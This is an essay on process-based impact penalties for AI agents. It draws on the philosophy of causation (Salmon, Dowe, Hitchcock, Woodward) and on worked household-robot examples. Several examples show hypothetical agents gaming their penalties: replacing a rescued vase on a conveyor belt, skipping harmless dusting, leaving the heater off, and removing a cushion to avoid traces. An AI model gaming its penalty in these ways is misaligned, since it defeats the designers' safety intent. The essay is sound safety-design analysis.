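# The mere-connection objection to process-based impact penalties for AI agents

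## What is a process-based impact penalty, and what would it count?

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward in proportion to the changes the agent makes beyond its task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. That reward usually covers little besides the task, so the agent has no reason to avoid damaging things the designer forgot to mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard example. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase on the way. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. The paper therefore suggested an "impact regularizer", a general penalty for changing the environment, so that the agent would prefer ways of doing its task that disturb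 little else.

A process-based impact penalty uses one possible definition of "changing the environment." It would count everything that an unbroken chain of physical processes links to the agent's action, without comparing it to what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Nobody seems to have built one. A designer could use a well-developed theory of causal connection from philosophy, but philosophers of science raised an objection to that theory in the 1990s.

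### Scoring an action

In the simplest version the agent gives every available action *a* the score

R(a) − λI(a)

and picks the action that scores highest. R(a) is the reward that the action earns for the task. I(a) is its impact, a number that grows with the changes made on the side. The weight λ (the Greek letter lambda) is zero or more, and with it the designer sets how many points of reward one unit of impact costs.

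Take a household robot whose owner tells it to fetch a cup. It has three options.

| Option | Reward | Cup | Vase | Log entries, heat, moving air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch carefully | 9 | delivered | whole | yes |
| Fetch quickly | 10 | delivered | broken | yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | not delivered | whole | none from fetching |

When λ is zero, the robot breaks the vase to gain one extra point. Suppose I(a) counts only broken vases. The quick fetch then scores 10 − λ and the careful one still scores 9, so the robot chooses the careful fetch whenever λ is above 1.

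If the impact measure also registers something for the careful fetch, λ is harder to choose, because it can be too high as well as too low. The robot prefers the careful fetch to the quick one when λ times the extra impact of the quick fetch is more than 1. It prefers the careful fetch to doing nothing when λ times the extra impact of the careful fetch over doing nothing is less than 9. If the broken vase adds 1 unit and the careful fetch has 4 units more than doing nothing, λ has to be between 1 and 2.25. In general, a workable λ exists only if the careful fetch exceeds doing nothing by less than nine times what the broken vase adds. Only these differences matter, so adding a million units to all three options would not change the robot's choice.

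Trained agents show a similar trade-off, though under a different kind of penalty from the one at issue here. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports results for agents trained at several values of λ in its test environments, where they build and remove patterns on a grid. The penalty almost always lowered task performance, and no single value of λ was clearly right.

### What existing penalties compare

Existing impact penalties calculate I(a) by comparing two states of the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) divides the design of a penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it.

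The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, and some recent work still uses it. In *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), the penalty is a weighted distance between the starting state and the present one. It leaves out the variables the agent is supposed to control and scales the others so that no variable's penalty strength exceeds λ. This baseline also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. If the owner eats an apple from the kitchen table, the robot loses points, which gives it a reason to guard the apple. Experiments in the 2018 paper produced this kind of interference.

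Most designers have therefore measured side effects against a world in which the agent does nothing, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) described as the usual approach at the time. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) found two versions in use. One compares the outcome with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The other, called stepwise inaction, restarts the comparison at every step from the state just before the latest action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise version. Its agent estimates the value of acting and the value of not acting in its current situation, and the penalty depends on the gap between them.

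Penalties that compare the actual outcome with what would have happened under inaction are counterfactual penalties. They solve the problem of the apple, since the owner would have eaten it anyway. But they can also create a bad incentive, which makes an alternative look appealing. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt that is carrying it towards destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent penalized for departing from that outcome lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it still requires someone to define "doing nothing", and *Challenges* points out that doing nothing is not always a safe policy. A driver who lets go of the wheel can cause a crash, for example, so that kind of inaction would be a poor baseline for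 measuring harm.

### Dependence and production

A comparison with inaction relies on one idea of causation. Hall argued in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that there are two, dependence and production, which philosophers had spent decades trying to combine into one. An event *e* depends on an earlier event *c* if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. An event *c* produces *e* if it helps to bring *e* about. Hall thought dependence was easy to analyse because this definition covers it completely. He found production harder and offered only a speculative account.

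An action can cause an outcome that does not depend on it. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy throws a split second earlier, so her rock shatters the bottle and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. Everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle, but the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it.

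Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, write the story as three equations, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit
- The bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

When both children throw, Suzy's rock hits, Billy's does not, and the bottle shatters. If we change Suzy's throw to 0 and leave Billy's at 1, Billy's rock hits and the last line still comes out as 1.

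A defender of dependence may answer that Suzy did make a difference, to the exact moment of the shattering and to the pattern of the shards. Hall repeats a reply from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Suppose Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, a propulsion system and instructions to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly how and when it actually does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the Smart Rock never has to adjust anything. Her throw now makes no difference even to the details, but she still broke the bottle. Hall admits that the example is silly, but it bears directly on impact penalties, because it shows that even a very fine-grained measure of deviation can miss what an agent did if a sufficiently competent backup would have produced the same outcome.

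Suppose a robot in Suzy's place fetches the cup quickly and knocks the vase to the floor with its elbow. If it had not moved, a second robot would have fetched the cup just as carelessly. Against a baseline of inaction, the first robot has almost no impact, because the vase would have been broken anyway. A penalty on production would still count the broken vase against the first robot. This is a household version of the backup-agent problem in *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital encyclopedia entry on AI alignment.

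This is the main attraction of the process-based approach. Part of it comes from a thesis that Hall calls Intrinsicness. Given the laws of nature, the character of the events running from Suzy's throw to the shattering is enough to make her throw a cause, and nothing in the surroundings, including Billy's rock, can change that. So a designer who penalizes production doesn't need to model other agents, guess what they would have done, or pick a baseline. The conveyor belt case is easier too, because an agent that puts the rescued vase back on the belt starts the motion that ends in the crash, and is penalized for the breakage. The agent is not penalized for the apple, at least as long as no process leads from the robot to the owner's appetite.

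Hall has two further theses about production. Transitivity is the thesis that whatever produces a cause of an event also produces the event. Locality is the thesis that a cause is connected to its effect by an unbroken series of intermediate events in space and time. A designer can use them to find an action's effects by starting at the action and following the connections outwards from one event to the next.

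Some harms have no such links. In another of Hall's stories, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no physical connection runs from the shot to the bombs. Similarly, the robot could carry off the cushion onto which a vase is about to fall. The breakage depends on the robot, but apart from stirring the air, the robot never touches the process that includes the fall and the impact. Phil Dowe, one of the main developers of the theory of causal processes, accepts such results. He argues in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* (2004) that preventing something, or failing to do something, is never strictly causing. He calls these cases "quasi-causation" and defines them by what would have happened otherwise. He even includes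 drowning someone, because the hands that hold the victim's head under water act by keeping oxygen out. This classification is awkward for a safety measure, because the penalty would count the death, if at all, through the grip and not through the missing oxygen.

### From marks to conserved quantities

"Bringing about" is vague without a definition of a connecting process. Philosophers had a reason to want one long before anyone proposed penalizing AI agents. According to special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, yet a strong rotating lamp can sweep a spot across a sufficiently distant wall faster than light. This breaks no law, because each patch of wall gets its light from the lamp and nothing travels along the wall. Hans Reichenbach concluded that physics needs to distinguish causal processes from mere appearances of a process, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's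 *Causal Processes* recounts. Any definition has to count a baseball in flight as a causal process and exclude a moving shadow.

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, proposed a test in 1984 that uses marks. Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, restated it in steps that come to the following:

- A process is anything that shows a consistent character over time.
- A mark is a change in one of its characteristics that occurs at a single place, where it meets something else.
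- A process transmits a mark between two points if the change is present at both and at every point between them, without any further interaction to keep it there.
- A causal process is one that can transmit a mark.
- A causal interaction is a meeting of two processes from which both come away changed, and in which both changes last beyond the meeting place.

A baseball passes the test because a scuff made as it leaves the bat stays on the ball into the stands without further intervention. A car's shadow moving along the side of a road, which is Salmon's example, fails the test. Its outline bends when it falls across a signpost but returns to its old shape once past the post, so the shadow cannot carry the mark.

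One difficulty with the test is that it relies on counterfactuals, which a process-based penalty is supposed to do without. If someone holds a red filter against the wall where the lamp's spot passes, the spot turns red there but white again as it moves on, so the test correctly classes it as a pseudo-process. Nancy Cartwright asked Salmon to imagine that someone had also fitted a red lens to the lamp a few nanoseconds earlier. The spot then turns red at the filter and stays red with no further interaction at the wall, so it appears to transmit the mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to require that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had held up the filter. His full 1984 definitions of transmission and interaction both contain clauses about what a process would have been like without the encounter. Philip Kitcher concluded that Salmon's theory rested on these counterfactuals and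 that the processes were in principle dispensable.

The mark test also wrongly counts some shadows as causal processes. Suppose a truck hits an overhanging branch, which permanently dents its roof. The truck's shadow then has a lasting dent as well, so it passes the test. The test could exclude some genuine causal processes too, because it relies on how a process behaves without interactions, and a sound wave can't exist without a medium to interact with.

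Dowe (1992), in *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory*, criticised the mark account as circular and vague and put conserved quantities in the place of marks. A conserved quantity is one whose total stays constant in a closed system. Mass-energy, momentum and electric charge are the usual examples, and current physics is the best guide to the rest of the list. Dowe's theory, in the form he settled on by 2000, needs only two definitions:

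- A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. (A world-line is the object's path through space and time.)
- A causal interaction is an intersection of world-lines that involves an exchange of a conserved quantity.

A flying baseball has momentum and energy, so its path is a causal process. When it strikes a window, it passes momentum to the glass, which is a causal interaction. The ball's shadow has a size, a shape and a speed, but physicists know of no conservation law for any of these. The dent in the truck's shadow no longer matters, because shape is not a conserved quantity. Neither definition mentions what would have happened otherwise.

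Salmon gave up marks and adopted an amended version of Dowe's approach. In his 1994 paper he replaced conserved quantities with invariant ones, which have the same value for all observers in relative motion. Electric charge is both conserved and invariant. Momentum is conserved, because each observer finds that its total in a closed system stays constant, but it is not invariant, because a train's momentum is zero for its passengers and large for someone standing beside the track. In *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon (1997) went back to conserved quantities but kept another amendment, that a process must *transmit* its quantity. A process transmits a quantity over a stretch if it has the same fixed amount at both ends and at every stage in between, and exchanges none of it along the way.

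Salmon required transmission in order to exclude the spot on the wall. The lit patches of wall contain energy at every moment, so someone could treat them as one object that possesses energy throughout. But the lamp has to supply that energy afresh at each place, so for Salmon the series of patches transmits nothing. Dowe excluded it because the patches are a succession of different things under a single name rather than one object.

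Hitchcock's *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995) raised the same problem with the example of a shadow moving across an electrically charged metal plate. The shaded area always contains the same amount of charge, and no lamp supplies it, so by Salmon's 1994 wording the shadow would seem to be a causal process. Both Dowe and Salmon answered that the charge belongs to the plate. Salmon added a test for anyone who insists on treating the shaded region as an object. If the region carried charge, the charge at each place would rise as the shadow arrived and fall as it left, but it stays the same.

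The disagreement between Dowe and Salmon mostly doesn't matter to a penalty designer, since both admit the baseball and exclude the shadow. But it does affect how many processes there are. On Salmon's strict definition, a process ends whenever it exchanges the relevant quantity, so a ball's flight through air consists of a huge number of short processes linked by collisions with molecules. Dowe would call the flight one process. Salmon thought the difference was mainly terminological and left the choice of level to practical convenience. That is reasonable in a theory of causation, but a penalty that counted processes would give very different totals for the same throw depending on that choice.

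### Counting traces

It is safer, then, to count the states that processes lead to. Call a later state a trace of an action if an unbroken chain of causal processes and causal interactions joins the two. Let T(a) be the set of traces of action *a*, apart from those that the task itself calls for. The process-based penalty is

I(a) = the sum of w(s) over all traces s in T(a),

where w(s) is the weight of a trace. If every trace has weight 1, the sum is a plain count. Other weights would let large traces cost more than small ones.

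In the broken vase case, the robot's elbow hits the vase and gives it momentum, which is an interaction. The vase falls, which is a process. It hits the floor, which is a second interaction, and the pieces slide along separate paths until friction stops them. Each piece at rest on the floor is a trace. This derivation doesn't require knowing whether a second robot was standing by.

The same procedure counts much more than the vase. As the robot fetches the cup, it records what it does, and a chain of electrical processes runs from its sensors and motors to the changed contents of its memory. Its motors warm up and pass energy to the surrounding air, and its arm pushes air aside. All of these effects meet the definition, just as the shards do, and they occur whether the robot fetches the cup carefully or quickly. The robot's shadow on the carpet is one of the few things in the room that the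 definition excludes.

Before calculating a penalty, designers would have to settle several questions that the philosophical theory doesn't answer. They have to choose which variables to count, since a broken vase leaves one trace if the vase is a single variable but forty if each fragment is its own. They have to decide whether a robot that stands still with its power on is acting, since it too gives off heat. They also have to decide which traces belong to the task. The cup in the owner's hand clearly does, but it is less clear whether the effects of the owner later drinking from it, washing it or perhaps dropping it do too. Arbital gives an example of an exemption that is too broad. A powerful AI system is told to paint all cars pink, and every further consequence of the cars' being pink is exempt. The exemption reasonably covers people noticing their pink cars, but if the paint consists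 of self-replicating machines, it also covers their spread.

### The nearest proposal

That entry also contains the closest thing to a process-based penalty that anyone has proposed in writing. It describes a hypothetical "low-impact agent", which carries out its task with as small a footprint as possible. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. The hope is that "have fewer side effects" is simpler to specify or teach than a complete list of bad effects, which would depend on everything people value. He first considers an obvious rule, "minimize the number of variables you causally affect".

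He raises the rule only to reject it, arguing that every act has some tiny influence on everything that comes later. He then suggests a counterfactual penalty, which fixes a policy that counts as doing nothing and measures the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of what the AI actually does.

The rule also leaves open what it means to affect a variable. Yudkowsky later describes this kind of impact as causal links that make variables occupy different states. "Different" could mean different from before, which suggests production, or different from what they would otherwise have been, which is dependence. The rule becomes a process-based penalty, with every weight set to 1, only if we take the first reading and add something like Dowe's definitions.

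Nobody appears to have built a system with a process-based impact penalty, under this name or another. The penalties in working systems, such as those in *Focused Skill Discovery* and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, compare states or estimated values, and none traces a physical process outwards from the agent's action. Predictions about how an agent would behave under a process-based penalty therefore rest on argument and worked examples.

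The argument starts from a criticism that Hitchcock made of Salmon's theory in 1995. James Woodward repeated it against the theory's successors in 2003, and Salmon accepted it. The criticism is that an unbroken chain of processes and interactions shows only that an action is connected to a later state, as a dab of chalk on a billiard ball is connected to whatever the ball hits. The chain does not show that any particular feature of the action is relevant to the outcome.

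## Why does a causal connection not show relevance?

Hitchcock's criticism came out of a debate about scientific explanation. In the decades after 1948, many philosophers accepted Carl Hempel's theory that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. Critics, Salmon among the most active, responded with valid deductions that explain nothing. In one, a sample of table salt dissolved in water because somebody had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all table salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water. In another, John Jones did not become pregnant last year because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and no man who does that becomes pregnant. The premises are true, but the spell and the pills are irrelevant to the outcomes.

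Salmon concluded that Hempel had left out causation. From 1984 he held that we explain an event by placing it in the network of causal processes and interactions that led to it. Hitchcock used the old examples against Salmon by asking whether that network excludes the spell.

### Hexed salt and blue chalk

If nothing passes from the witch to the salt, Salmon can dismiss the spell for lack of a causal connection, so Hitchcock has her touch the salt with a wand. The touch is a genuine causal interaction, and an unbroken chain runs from the wand to the dissolved salt. A chain also runs from the pills to Jones's body, where they dissolve and enter his bloodstream. Salmon's theory gives no reason to dismiss either the spell or the pills.

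Dissolving and digestion are complicated, which leaves open whether a closer look at the processes would expose the irrelevant ones, so Hitchcock built a simpler case. The cue ball, the eight ball and a corner pocket lie in a straight line, and a pool player sinks the eight ball. She had chalked her cue, and some of the chalk left a blue spot on the cue ball. (The chalking itself may have helped her by stopping the tip from slipping, but the example is only about the spot.) The network behind the sunken eight ball has four parts: the cue striking the cue ball, the cue ball rolling, the collision, and the eight ball rolling. The cue gave the cue ball its momentum and its blue spot in the same instant, and the ball carried both to the collision, but only the momentum matters to where the eight ball goes.

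Salmon cannot pick out the relevant properties as the ones that make the ball's path a causal process. In his 1984 theory, a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. The blue spot and the new momentum are both marks, because the ball would not have had either without the cue and it kept both as it rolled. Either is enough to class the rolling ball as a causal process, and the theory has no basis for ranking one above the other.

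Hitchcock argues that relevance holds between properties, while Salmon's network joins regions of space and time. The cue ball's path is one such region, and all of the ball's properties travel along it. Tracing a line from the cue to the pocket shows only that some later properties depend on some earlier ones, while an explanation must identify which depend on which.

### Why conserved quantities do not help

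Dowe's theory replaces marks with conserved quantities, which rules out colour, but Hitchcock argued that it has the same problem. The cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and electric charge. Physicists count all three as conserved, so any of them would qualify the ball's path as a causal process. Yet only the linear momentum is relevant to where the eight ball ends up, if we ignore the small exchanges with the table, as Hitchcock does.

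Pool is also the kind of case that suits the theory best. Many properties that people want to explain have no conservation law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists being pregnant and being hexed salt among them. A birth control pill consists of matter with mass and charge, so it is a causal process whether Mr Jones or a woman takes it, even though it has a bearing on pregnancy only in the woman's case.

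A vase raises the same difficulty for a penalty designer. Breaking it changes neither its total mass nor its total charge. The designer wants to keep the vase in one piece, but being in one piece is not a property on the physicists' list.

Hitchcock still considered causal processes physically legitimate and philosophically interesting. But he pointed out that our judgements of relevance closely follow our judgements about what would have happened otherwise. The salt would have dissolved without the spell, and the eight ball would have gone in without the blue spot. He concluded only that a successful theory of explanation should make relevance look roughly like this kind of dependence, and did not define relevance as dependence.

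### What if things had been different?

Hitchcock cited James Woodward's approach as an example of a better one. Woodward had argued since 1979 that an explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Its laws must contain variables, and we must be able to derive different outcomes by changing the values of those variables.

The textbook treatment of the pool shot meets this requirement. Suppose a cue ball of mass m travels at speed v and hits a stationary eight ball of mass M head-on, without losing energy to heat or sound. Conservation of momentum and energy then gives the speed of the eight ball after the collision as

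2mv / (m + M).

If the balls have equal masses, the eight ball leaves at v, the speed at which the cue ball arrives. A cue ball arriving at two metres a second sends the eight ball off at two metres a second. If the cue ball arrives at a tenth of that speed, the eight ball also leaves at a tenth of that speed and may well stop short of the pocket. The formula does not include colour, so explaining the shot by the blue spot falsely suggests that the player would have missed without it.

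Woodward (2007) notes that process theorists often deny that causation involves such comparisons. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he objected that the feature that makes a process causal, its transmission of some conserved quantity or other, gives us no information about which of its features matter to the outcome (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Woodward's second argument concerns systems with very many parts. Suppose a gas spreads into a larger container and settles at a lower pressure. A mole of gas, the standard quantity in chemistry, has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, too many for anyone to trace. Woodward pointed out in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* (1989) that it doesn't help to say only that the gas consists of colliding molecules and that its behaviour somehow results from this, which is true but trivial. Physicists instead make general assumptions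 about the spread of molecular speeds and the forces in collisions, and use them to derive the behaviour of the gas as a whole.

Even a complete record of every molecule's path would leave out part of the explanation of the final pressure. The molecules could have taken an enormous number of other paths and produced the same pressure, which helps to explain the result by showing that it was no fluke. An account of only the actual history cannot include this fact, because it concerns histories that did not happen.

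Woodward makes the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, using the price of oranges as an example. A freeze reduces the supply and the price goes up. A full description of the physical processes involved in the sales would record who paid by cheque and who heard about the freeze by email. To a first approximation, these details don't affect the price, which would have been the same if everyone had paid cash.

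A process-based penalty would leave out the same kind of information as the record of the molecules. In the case of the robot's elbow and the vase, the set of traces would include where every fragment came to rest, but not that almost any fall from that height breaks a vase, or that the elbow would have missed if the robot had turned a little more slowly. A designer who wants a more careful robot needs to know about the speed of the turn, not the resting place of the fragments.

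### Salmon's concession

Salmon replied in 1997 that Hitchcock's criticism "is sound". He compared his network to a model of a telephone system that shows the lines and connections but not the messages. But he thought conserved quantities were an improvement, because they at least identify what the processes carry.

Salmon's new example was a baseball that breaks a window. As the ball hits the glass, air molecules and the sound of the players' shouts are hitting it too. All of them interact with the window, but windows very seldom break when only air and shouts reach them. Salmon stressed that this is an observed frequency and not speculation. He now held that an explanation needs both a connecting process and statistical relevance, meaning that the factor's presence changes the probability of the outcome. He admitted that he had virtually neglected statistical relevance.

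Tracing causal processes can rule out factors that are merely correlated with an outcome, as another of Salmon's examples shows. A businesswoman usually takes the eight o'clock bus and makes herself instant coffee at the office. On some days she takes the seven o'clock bus, and then she finds a visiting colleague and freshly brewed coffee. Taking the early bus is correlated with both, but no process runs from her boarding the bus to the brewing of the coffee. The common cause is an appointment that her secretary made by telephone the day before. Ruling out such factors is useful to a penalty designer, who doesn't want the robot to lose points for every misfortune that tends to happen on days when it is working. Tracing processes doesn't help with the wand or the chalk, because there the connection is real.

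### Dowe's camera flash and heater

Dowe treated the objection in two different ways. In *Connecting Causes and Effects* (2000), he used the name "naïve process theory" for the view that two events are cause and effect whenever a continuous line of processes and interactions joins them. He judged it inadequate because of "misconnections" like the chalk, and proposed a stricter definition that follows particular quantities along the line. If the line switches from one quantity to another, the switch must occur in an interaction that changes both. Suppose a steel ball picks up an electric charge as it rolls and later hits another ball. No interaction links its charge to its momentum, so by this definition the charging is not a cause of the collision. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the definition doesn't settle the chalk case until someone translates "chalking a ball"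 into conserved quantities.

Four years later, in *Causation and Misconnections*, Dowe (2004) suggested instead that the misconnections are causes after all, an idea that had come up in a conversation with Salmon. He describes someone photographing a game of billiards. The flash lights up the balls just as the white hits the black, and the black ball goes into the pocket. A little energy passes from the light to the black ball, so a chain runs from taking the photograph to sinking the ball, but intuitively the flash had nothing to do with the ball going in.

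Dowe agrees that the flash is not a cause if its light makes no difference to the balls' momentum when we apply the conservation law. But on his theory, even a negligible difference makes it a cause. For example, a hundredth of a joule of light absorbed by a ball rolling at one metre a second would change the ball's momentum by roughly one part in five billion, and that would be enough.

Dowe explains why this sounds wrong by appealing to a tradition that goes back to John Stuart Mill. The full cause of an explosion includes the oxygen as well as the striking of the match, but people name the match because somebody controls it and may have to answer for it. Such choices reflect human interests, and Dowe treats them as a matter for "pragmatics", the study of how interests and context affect what people say. He handles long causal chains the same way. A mother sends her son to buy milk, and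 he steals some chocolate at the shop. She caused him to be in the shop, and his being there led to the theft, so she is among its causes, even if nobody would say so.

The heater is a harder case, because its contribution is neither small nor remote. John turns on a heater, Jane opens a window, and later the room is colder than before. A chain of processes connects the heater to the cold room, yet the heater counteracted the cooling. Dowe answers that "colder than before" is not a proper effect, since it covers a range of possible temperatures. He holds that causes bring about exact states, such as the room being 4°C, and that both the heater and the window contributed to that state. He expects most people to deny that the heater made the room colder but to accept that the heater, together with other factors, made it 4°C an hour later. Since the physical process is the same in both cases,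 he attributes the difference to what we focus on when we consider each question.

Douglas Ehring, reviewing Dowe's earlier treatment of the heater, still found the result counterintuitive. Dowe is not much troubled by such complaints, because his theory is about causation as physics reveals it, and he doubts that philosophers' intuitions are good evidence even of what ordinary people think. This is reasonable as a defence of a theory of causation, since physicists keep a conservation law even when its consequences sound odd.

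### From explanation to penalty

A penalty designer can't simply adopt this defence, even though an impact penalty doesn't explain anything to anyone and its designer need not care how people use the word "cause". Dowe's defence relies on the people who hear an explanation to disregard the contributions that don't matter to them, since the theory includes every contribution. An agent with a process-based penalty receives only the number I(a). That sum already includes both the flash and the white ball, and there is no listener to disregard the flash.

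Suppose the designer gives a broken vase a weight of 1 and everything else, including logs and heat, a weight of 0. A robot is dusting a shelf. It earns 5 points for dusting everything and 4 if it leaves out the vase. The robot can predict that the cat will knock the vase to the floor that afternoon, whether or not the vase has been dusted. If the robot dusts the vase, an unbroken causal chain runs from the duster to the vase, which stands on the shelf until the cat hits it, and then to the shards. The broken vase is therefore a trace of the dusting, just as the dissolved salt is a trace of the wand. Dusting everything scores 5 − λ, and leaving out the vase scores 4 (ignoring the air that the robot stirs as it passes). If λ is above 1, the robot will leave out the vase.

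In the cup example, λ also had to be above 1 to stop the robot from breaking the vase itself. With these rewards, any λ that prevents the real damage also prevents the harmless dusting. The robot compares its options, so in a sense it considers what would happen if it acted differently. But it compares how much harm each option is connected to, even though the same vase ends up on the floor either way.

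A simple comparison with inaction would handle the dusting correctly and fail elsewhere, as the case of the careless second robot showed.

| What the robot does | Does a chain lead to the breakage? | Would the vase have survived if the robot had done nothing? | Did the robot's contribution matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the vase with its elbow | yes | yes | yes |
| Hits it while a careless second robot stands by | yes | no | yes |
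| Dusts it before the cat knocks it down | yes | no | no |

The process-based penalty is the same in all three rows. A comparison with inaction doesn't distinguish the dusting from the elbow push with a second robot standing by. These two cases differ because the elbow's push sent the vase to the floor and the duster's touch did not, which is Hitchcock's distinction between the momentum and the chalk.

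Suppose a robot turns on the heater for its owner, who then opens a window, and the temperature falls to 4°C. Without the heater, it would have fallen to 1°C. If the penalty gives cold rooms a positive weight, the robot loses points for the cold room even though turning on the heater kept it warmer. If the robot had left the heater off, no causal chain would have connected it to the cold, and it would have lost no points. The penalty therefore favors leaving the heater off, even though the owner would be colder.

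A designer cannot easily supply the pragmatics in advance. A cut-off for tiny contributions would exclude the camera flash but not a heater, which can easily put a kilowatt into a room. Adjusting the weights does not help either. In the formula for I(a), the weight w(s) depends only on the later state, so a broken vase carries the same penalty whether an elbow or a duster connects it to the robot. Relevance depends on what about the action mattered to the state, and the formula has no term for that. A designer could add exceptions by hand, for dusting, heaters and so on, but a general penalty was meant to avoid such lists.

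Dowe's distrust of ordinary intuitions about causation is also a problem for the designer. He worries that they lean towards human interests such as responsibility, which he does not consider part of causation itself. That may be a good reason to set them aside in a physical theory, but a penalty counts an agent's actions against it, which is much closer to assigning responsibility than to doing physics. Restricting effects to exact states causes a similar problem, because the designer cares about descriptions that fit many states. "The vase is broken" fits countless arrangements of fragments, just as "colder than before" fits many temperatures.

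### Tracking harm without explaining it

The best defence of the process-based penalty does not rely on relevance. A car insurer can sensibly charge by the mile without a theory of why any particular crash happened. Most miles involve no crash, but people who drive more tend to have more accidents. Similarly, the amount of trace could be a useful number even if most individual traces are irrelevant to anything that matters.

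Let H(a) be the harm that action *a* does, and suppose that I(a) = c + kH(a), where c is the same for every action and k is a positive constant. The agent's score is then R(a) − λkH(a) − λc. Because λc is the same for every option, the agent chooses exactly as if the designer had penalized harm directly. An imperfect match leads to the same choice as long as errors in the count don't change which option scores highest.

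A correlation between causal connections and harm is plausible on a large scale. A robot that knocks down a wall to shorten its route to the kitchen disturbs far more than one that walks around it. Hitchcock's and Woodward's arguments do not rule out this correlation, since they concern what we can infer about an outcome from a connection, not whether connections and harms tend to occur together. There are no measurements for or against it because no working process-based penalty exists.

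The dusting and heater cases count against the correlation, though, because the errors in them are not random. Looking after fragile things means touching them, and some will break later for other reasons. A robot that cleans, repairs and carries such things will therefore be causally linked to far more damage that it did not do than an idle robot will.

A driver who wants a lower insurance premium has to drive less, which reduces the risk. To lower its penalty, however, an agent can look for actions that leave less trace but do just as much harm, such as taking away the cushion onto which a vase is about to fall. A correlation between the penalty and harm that holds across ordinary actions may therefore fail for the ones the agent picks.

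The defence also requires the count to separate careful actions from careless ones. This is easy when every weight except the vase's is zero, but much harder once log entries, heat and moving air are counted again.

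## What happens if every action leaves traces everywhere?

A robot that fetches a cup pushes air aside, and some of that air hits the vase. Each collision between molecules passes on a little momentum, so a continuous chain of collisions connects the robot's arm to the vase. By the definition of a trace, the unbroken vase is therefore a trace of the careful fetch, just as the broken vase is a trace of the quick one, so breaking the vase adds nothing to a simple count of traces. Counting the vase as forty fragments doesn't help, because the air also disturbs the same forty parts when the vase is whole.

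Yudkowsky makes the general form of this argument in Arbital. Twitching a thumb or firing a neuron moves atoms, which send out gravitational ripples that eventually exert a minute force on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Even just making a decision, an AI system switches transistors, which moves electrons. So every act affects everything in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal from the act can reach without going faster than light. The robot's options all start in the same kitchen at the same moment, so they have practically the same light cone, and a count of affected variables gives the same enormous number for each. A penalty is saturated when it is equally large, or nearly so, for every action.

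Across a galaxy, the argument depends on gravity. It is debatable whether gravity fits Dowe's definition of an interaction, because general relativity gives no agreed way to say how much energy a gravitational field has at a particular place. Within a room, the argument needs only ordinary collisions. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, estimates that a molecule of air moves at about 500 metres a second and collides about five billion times a second. A disturbance in air travels at roughly the speed of sound, so it crosses a five-metre kitchen in about 15 milliseconds. By then, chains of collisions lead from the robot's arm to practically every molecule in the room. At the same speed, a disturbance reaches the other side of the Earth in less than a day.

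### Triviality and paralysis

Suppose the penalty counts the same number of traces, C, for every option, including doing nothing. The careful fetch scores 9 − λC, the quick fetch 10 − λC, and doing nothing 0 − λC. For any value of λ, the robot fetches quickly and breaks the vase, as it would with no penalty.

A designer could reasonably count no traces for a robot that does nothing, since it has not acted. This changes the result but doesn't save the vase. The table shows the scores when C is 1,000.

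| Option | Reward | Traces | Score at λ = 0.005 | Score at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch carefully | 9 | 1,000 | 4 | −11 |
| Fetch quickly | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.005 the robot breaks the vase, and at λ = 0.02 it does nothing. It switches at λ = 0.01, where the penalty for acting equals the 10 points that the quick fetch earns. No value of λ makes the robot fetch carefully, because the quick fetch always scores one point more than the careful one.

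The same holds for any set of actions. Let *a*\* be the action with the highest reward. Every action loses λC, so *a*\* still scores higher than the others, and the agent only has to compare it with doing nothing. If inaction earns no reward, the agent takes *a*\* when R(*a*\*) is greater than λC and otherwise stays idle. The same saturated penalty is therefore trivial when λ is low and paralyzing when λ is high.

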